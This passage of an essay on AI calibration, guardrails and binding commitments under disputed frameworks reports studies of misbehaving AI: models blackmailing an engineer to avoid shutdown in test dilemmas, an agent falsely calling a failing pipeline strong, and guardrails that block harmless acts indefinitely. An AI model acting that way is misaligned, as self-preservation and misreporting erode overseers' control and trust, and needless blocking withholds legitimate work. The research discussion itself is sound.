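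The Brier score depends on how often a model is right as well as on its calibration, so a model can do worse than a guesser without being miscalibrated. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and always says 70% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21. However, a perfectly calibrated model's expected score is at most 0.25, so the worst result, 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is strong evidence of miscalibration. Models released since then may do better.

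*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A model that asks for help whenever its stated confidence is low would therefore ask too rarely about hard tasks and too often about the easiest ones.

Agents that carry out longer tasks can be much worse calibrated. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. If a success gains 1 and a failure loses 1, such an agent expects to gain 0.54 per task but loses 0.56 on average. Prompting the agents to look for bugs gave the best calibration. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tested agents on AI research, one agent said its pipeline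 was in a "strong state" when its average return was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline.

Models act on their confidence to some extent. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B's confidence predicted whether it would decline to answer. However, it tended to keep answering until its confidence fell below about 39%. This threshold makes sense if a wrong answer loses about 0.63 times as much as a right answer gains. If the loss and gain are equal, the threshold should be 50%, and for a medical question it should probably be much higher.

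A monitor may be able to predict an agent's success without asking the agent. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted success on coding and database tasks from models' internal representations better than methods based on the models' output did. They used three fairly small models, so the result may not carry over to the most capable ones.

Estimates of rare harms are harder to check than confidence in an answer. Showing that the risk is below one in 1,000 per act, at the usual 95% confidence level, takes about 3,000 independent acts without harm. Researchers can't collect such a record for a catastrophe that would end the experiment.

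### The costs of caution

A guardrail that acts on the highest credible risk can block useful acts indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that some simple theories may wrongly predict harm from a harmless act however much data the agent collects, and they had no bound on how much this would hamper the agent. The agent may never get the evidence that would refute such a theory, because the guardrail stops it from trying the act. Aryal and colleagues describe an agent choosing between two slot machine arms. It knows only that the first pays out between 30% and 70% of the time and the second between 40% and 80%. It always pulls the second arm, even if the first keeps paying out more often. That is sensible if somebody is trying to trick the agent, but otherwise it could miss an average of 0.3 payouts per pull forever.

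Asking for help reduces this problem but takes up the mentor's time. Cohen and Hutter prove that requests eventually become rare, but they don't say when. Plaut and colleagues guarantee that the total number of requests grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, which still allows a great many. A total that grows as T^0.9, for example, allows about 250,000 requests in the first million steps. A person who has to answer that many may start approving whatever the agent suggests. In both designs the mentor chooses the action, which is safer than approving the agent's own plan because, as Cohen and Hutter note, people who would never get into a complicated disaster themselves may still fail to recognise the steps that lead to one.

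The fallback can also be dangerous. Stopping is usually safe for a driverless car in a car park, but not in the fast lane of a motorway. Suppose the agent needs to act quickly under the neutral model, so the "safe" act is worth −100 instead of 1. With β = 0.97, the agent drops the neutral model and still chooses the "safe" act, although its average value is now −1.02, compared with 5 for the risky one. With β = 0.99, the agent keeps all three models. The worst cases are −100 for the "safe" act and −50 for the risky one, so the more pessimistic agent takes the risky act.

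The 2026 guardrail compares the risk of each act with the risk of abstaining, so it allows an act that makes harm less likely. But it never blocks abstaining, even when the predictor expects abstaining to lead to harm, because abstaining adds no risk compared with itself.

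## AI commitments that depend on a disputed framework

Guardrails and mentors help an agent only after somebody has decided what counts as harm. They can't settle a case in which the result is a disaster under one theory of evidence or value and a success under another. The problem is worst for commitments, which are decisions that bind later choices and are hard or impossible to reverse.

### Mistakes that no outcome reveals

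The agent in the earlier example had to decide whether to help distant strangers it would never observe. Cooperation between such agents is usually called acausal trade. A future AI might have to decide whether to promise a large share of its resources to acausal trade, and if the promise were a mistake, no later event would reveal it.

Whether it is a mistake depends on how likely the strangers are to reason as the AI does, and on whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about theirs. More observation may not help. The strangers may avoid basing their choices on what they learn about their partners, because doing so could change the terms they get.

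Leaving such questions to future AIs may not settle them, even though those AIs will presumably be better at thinking than we are. Suppose one of them puts the probability that the strangers reason as it does at 0.213, and somebody asks why anyone should trust that number. The AI can point to its excellent forecasting record, but that record covers events that people could check, and the AI needs a further principle to apply it to strangers whom nobody can observe. It can ask copies of itself to reflect on that principle, but the copies begin with the same assumptions. It can look up what its developers believed and idealise their views, but then it must decide what "idealise" means.

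The first AIs that people trust with questions about priors and decision theory will shape their successors, so a bad starting point could last. An AI may be obedient and brilliant at tasks people can check and still approach these questions poorly, and people could not tell this from its good behaviour. Leaving the questions to a large group of human thinkers would avoid some of the risk, but somebody would have to choose the group, and competition might favour certain views for reasons unrelated to their merit.

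None of this proves that future AIs will get these questions wrong. The argument depends on the premise that an AI can be good at checkable tasks without having good views on uncheckable ones, and there is some recent evidence about that premise.

### Does good training carry over?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected their papers. This supports the premise only indirectly, because nobody has the authority to judge which prior is correct that reviewers have to judge papers. Reviewers can recognise a bad paper, so developers could train agents on their verdicts, and the next agents may do better.

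Research on alignment training is more relevant, because it concerns values as well as ability. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing very similar temptations cut its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave thoughtful ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%.

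The most efficient training data, conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, looked quite different from the test. Training on these conversations matched the best result from dilemmas that resembled the test, with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. So training in one kind of situation can improve behaviour in another, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to leave hard questions to later AIs.

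But Kutasov and colleagues knew the right answer in advance, since hardly anyone thinks the model should blackmail the engineer. They also tried selecting examples with the preference model, which scores responses during training, and this worked even less well. They suspect the preference model was poor at judging how an AI should behave in such situations. They noticed the poor results because they had an independent test. Without one, a grader's mistaken treatment of priors could go unnoticed indefinitely.

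The best evidence that starting points matter comes from Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), who trained models on documents discussing a specification of intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Models given identical alignment training could still adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed. If the same happens with attitudes to evidence, two AIs trained on the same good examples could learn different theories of when to act.

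They might also struggle to find out which theory each AI had learned. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Asking the model is not reliable either. After training on documents about Claude's values, the models Kutasov and colleagues tested gave different answers when asked what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe.

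In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful that developers can train wisdom. They define it as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't solve, such as choosing between values with no common scale. In one example, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. An AI with that habit would be less likely to act on its 0.213 without asking anyone. The habit is worth having, but the AI never hears from the strangers, so it can't learn whose advice to trust the way the cardiologist does, by seeing whether the patient recovers.

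Together, these studies moderately support the premise. Good training sometimes carries over to unfamiliar situations, but what carries over depends on what preceded that training, and the studies measured success on questions where the researchers could recognise a good answer.

### Why an agent might commit before thinking

An agent could postpone irreversible decisions because they are so hard to judge, but other agents may reward whoever commits first.

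In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, analyses a version in which one driver, Alice, faces an opponent who can predict her perfectly and moves first. Alice gets 0 if only the opponent swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. Once the opponent has decided to drive straight, Alice does better to swerve. If the opponent foresees that she will swerve, he drives straight and she gets −1. But if she is certain to drive straight whatever happens, the opponent foresees a crash and swerves, so she gets 0.

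An updateless decision procedure gives Alice this advantage. She chooses the plan that looks best from her standpoint before seeing her opponent's move, and follows it even if another act looks better afterwards. Elga saw no reason why a rational person must keep to a plan, but Alice has a practical reason, because her opponent behaves differently towards people who keep to their plans.

The opponent can reason the same way, so each has an incentive to commit first. Macé and colleagues worry that such a commitment race could push early, very capable AIs into binding themselves before they have thought of everything relevant. In Chicken, two drivers who both commit to going straight will crash.

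### Two commitments that go wrong

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing a sum of money. Bob proposes a split, and if Alice rejects it, neither gets anything. Alice is afraid of conflict, so she commits to accepting any offer above 20%. Bob learns of this, offers her 21% and keeps 79%.

Alice had not thought of a policy that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed for such games, which is to accept an unfair offer only some of the time, so that it earns less on average than a fair one. If Alice thinks half the money is fair, she would accept 21% with a probability just below 50/79, or about 63%. Bob would then earn slightly less than half the money on average by offering 21%, so he would do better to propose an even split. The drawback is that if Bob stubbornly offers 21% anyway, both get nothing about 37% of the time. Alice would still have preferred this policy by her own beliefs, but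 her commitment prevents her from using it.

More careful wording doesn't necessarily solve the problem. An AI might commit to doing whatever the wisest version of its original self would have wanted. To make this precise, it might define "wisest" using the hypotheses it can currently describe and its current principles for choosing priors and picture of what exists. If it later concludes that Bayesianism is wrong and stops thinking in terms of priors, the commitment will still require it to act on them.

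The coin's owner would have the same problem if they signed a contract to replace the coin whenever the posterior probability that it is fair is below 1/5, and then became a frequentist. The contract would depend on a number the owner now considers meaningless. Alice was missing an option when she committed, whereas the AI and the owner committed to a standard for judging options and later rejected it.

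### Keeping a commitment open to new ideas

Macé and colleagues propose open-minded updatelessness, in which an agent still judges plans from the earlier standpoint but corrects that standpoint when it thinks of a new hypothesis. In their example, Alice at first assumes that her opponent in Chicken will respond to her plan, so she plans to always drive straight. Then the opponent drives straight, and she thinks of the hypothesis that some drivers are reckless and never swerve.

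A closed-minded Alice ignores the new idea and keeps to her plan. An ordinary opponent would have predicted this and swerved, so the driver in front of her must be reckless, and she crashes. An open-minded Alice asks what probability p she should have given to a reckless opponent at the outset, had she thought of it. Always driving straight is worth −10p on average, because she crashes into reckless opponents and beats the others. Swerving whenever the opponent drives straight is worth −1. Alice should therefore swerve if p is above 1/10.

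This differs from ordinary updating because Alice does not ask how likely this particular opponent is to be reckless. If p is 0.05, she keeps driving and crashes. Her plan was worth −0.5 beforehand, which is better than −1, because it would have beaten all the ordinary opponents she might have met.

Ordinary opponents can also exploit open-mindedness. If p is 0.5, an ordinary opponent can predict that driving straight will make Alice think of reckless drivers and swerve.

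| Alice's approach, if p is 0.5 | Against an ordinary opponent | Against a reckless one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| open-minded | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Macé and colleagues also consider an Alice who accepts new ideas unless that would let someone exploit her. In this example, she behaves like the closed-minded Alice and crashes into reckless drivers. They show that no approach can always be both unexploitable and best from the earlier standpoint, and they prefer to accept some exploitation. That preference seems right when a crash is ten times as bad as backing down, but it is less obviously right for an agent that will meet thousands of opponents who all know which ideas to plant.

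The answer depends on p, and there is no agreed way to set its value. Under one popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, people who think of a new hypothesis keep the ratios between the probabilities of their old ones. This doesn't help Alice, because she had only one hypothesis about her opponent and the rule does not determine how much probability the new one should get. Critics also argue that a new idea can be evidence about the old hypotheses. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, says that there is a well-developed theory of how to respond to new evidence but no satisfactory one for new ideas.

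### Who decides what counts as wiser?

Revising its prior would not help the AI that gave up Bayesianism, because it no longer wants any prior. An extension, sometimes called really open-minded updatelessness, would let the agent revise its plan in any way that a maximally wise version of itself would endorse. Those revisions could include new principles of evidence or a new decision theory.

No one has yet specified this version well enough to build it. If the developers define wisdom in detail, they may lock in their own mistakes, as the AI in the example did. If they leave it vague, the agent cannot distinguish learning from manipulation or aimless drift. They could define it as what the agent would think with full information, but no real agent has full information, and somebody would have to say which information matters most. A practical compromise would be to lock in a rough definition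 that is good enough, but deciding what is good enough already requires a view about wisdom.

The agent may also want to stop being open-minded. Macé and colleagues suggest this could happen if open-mindedness takes too much computation, if the agent expects it to lead to beliefs or preferences it currently rejects, or if others respond better to a more predictable agent. The incentive to be predictable could be strong in a commitment race.

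An agent that never reconsiders can also act absurdly. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin, it lands tails, and the predictor asks the agent for £100. Had it landed heads, the predictor would have paid £1,000 to anyone who would pay after tails. Judged from before the toss, a policy of paying is worth £450 on average, so an updateless agent pays. If the predictor returns every day with a fresh offer about the same toss, the calculation never changes and the agent pays every day. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) opens with a repeated game of this type, played on a single coin toss. "UDT" is updateless decision theory, which treats the best plan from the earlier standpoint as the correct one. An agent can follow an updateless procedure for its practical benefits without accepting that theory.

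### When waiting is worth the cost

An agent that isn't in a race can often avoid these problems by waiting. Suppose a commitment gains 10 if framework A is correct and loses 100 if framework B is correct. Waiting reduces the payoff by 2, but the agent then learns which framework is correct and acts on it. As before, an option's shortfall is how much less it yields than the best option under the same framework.

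| Option | Result under A | Result under B | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| commit now | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| wait, then choose | 8 | −2 | 2 |
| never commit | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Waiting has by far the smallest worst shortfall. The agent can work this out without assigning a probability to A, so it needn't use one disputed framework to weigh the two. An agent that does assign a probability and maximizes expected value would also wait, unless it was more than 98% confident in A, when it would commit now, or less than 20% confident, when it would never commit. A pessimistic agent of the kind Cohen and Hutter describe would consider only the worst result and never commit, giving up the 8 that waiting earns under A.

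The calculation assumes that a unit means the same thing under both frameworks. Suppose supporters of A say that everything at stake under their framework, including the loss from delay, matters sixty times as much as the table indicates. Waiting would then fall short by 120 under A, and committing now, which falls short by at most 100, would have the smallest worst shortfall. The assumption is much easier to defend when both frameworks measure results in lives or money and disagree only about probabilities than when they disagree about what is valuable.

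It also assumes that waiting will settle the dispute. Statisticians have argued about the stopping rule for more than sixty years, so the agent can't take this for granted. An agent that waits, and refuses to commit if the dispute stays open, still has a smaller worst shortfall than one that refuses at once, as long as the chance of a settlement is above 20%. At 50%, the worst shortfall from waiting is 7. But the two frameworks may also disagree about the chance of a settlement.

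Thinking for longer can also produce the wrong answer. If reflection picks the wrong framework 10% of the time, an agent that waits under B loses 12 on average, 2 from the delay and 10 from the risk that it still commits. Never committing is then the safer choice. The break-even error rate is only 8%, which is hard to achieve in philosophy, and there is no neutral way to measure the actual error rate. Supporters of A will tend to think that reflection has gone well when it leads to A.

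### Rivals and deadlines

A rival can make waiting much worse by committing first. Suppose that any agent that has not committed today loses 30 to a rival, whether or not it commits later. Committing now still risks a shortfall of 70 under B, while the worst shortfall from waiting is 32, made up of the 30 lost to the rival and 2 for the delay. Committing now has the smaller worst shortfall only if the rival can impose a loss of more than 49. Competition therefore has to be severe to justify committing now in this example, though milder competition would be enough if the loss under B were smaller.

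If the rival is making the same calculation, both would usually do better to slow down together. But an agreement to wait depends on each AI believing that the other is waiting, and it is hard to enforce when neither can inspect the other. This is one reason for developers to deal with commitment races before deployment, while the people involved can still talk to each other.

If the opportunity expires before anyone settles the dispute, waiting has the same result as refusing, except that the agent also loses 2. An agent that must promise something today can sometimes make a partial commitment, such as promising a small amount, or promising to follow a stated policy for a year and then review it. This limits the loss under B, but a promise with an exit deters rivals less, so it works better for investments than for Chicken.

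Bargainers can also use commitments to make conflict less destructive rather than to win it. In a safe Pareto improvement, two AIs agree to bargain as they would have without the agreement, but to replace any fight that results with something less harmful. Neither should end up worse off than without the agreement. This is probably among the best candidates for a commitment that every framework could accept, but Alice still has to judge how Bob would have bargained without the agreement. Her evidence is only indirect, because that bargaining never happened, and she and Bob may interpret the evidence differently.

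### What developers tell their models

AI companies already have to tell their models how to handle contested ethics and actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published their instructions, which have different starting points.

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announces a long description of the values the company wants Claude to have, together with the reasons for them. This fits the finding that examples with reasons change behaviour more than examples without them. *Claude’s Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, although it adds that some specialised models do not fully fit it. It uses human terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default, given how much of the training text comes from people.

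In the version of Claude's constitution released in January 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to treat moral questions as open and to hold calibrated uncertainty across ethical views instead of adopting one framework. This is sensible, but calibration in Dawid's sense requires outcomes, and nobody can count how often the moral claims that Claude considers 70% likely turn out to be true. The instruction can still discourage overconfidence. Anthropic also wanted Claude to keep to widely shared norms in its behaviour and to treat an argument for violating them as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, which is a more practical safeguard.

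OpenAI puts more emphasis on who has authority. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the core of the specification as a chain of command, which determines whose instructions apply when those of OpenAI, developers and users conflict. If an instruction leaves out details, the model should fill them in while carefully controlling its real-world effects. In the October version of the specification, OpenAI (2025) also wanted models to limit the damage from their own errors by expressing uncertainty, staying within bounds and giving users what they need to make their own decisions.

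When an AI's commitment depends on a disputed framework, the chain of command has the advantage that a person can answer for the choice. But that person may never have considered the dispute and may simply accept whatever framework the AI used to describe the options. Anthropic's approach gives the model more room to notice the dispute, but it relies more on the model's own judgement, even though that judgement is in doubt.

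Both companies also want caution about real-world consequences. In January 2026 Anthropic told Claude to take special care over destructive actions during autonomous work, because the moment before such an action is usually the best time to stop and ask a person. That rule works well for an agent about to delete a database, but it is harder to apply to Alice, who committed herself just by settling on a policy that Bob could predict. She deleted nothing and sent no message, so there was no obvious moment to stop and ask.
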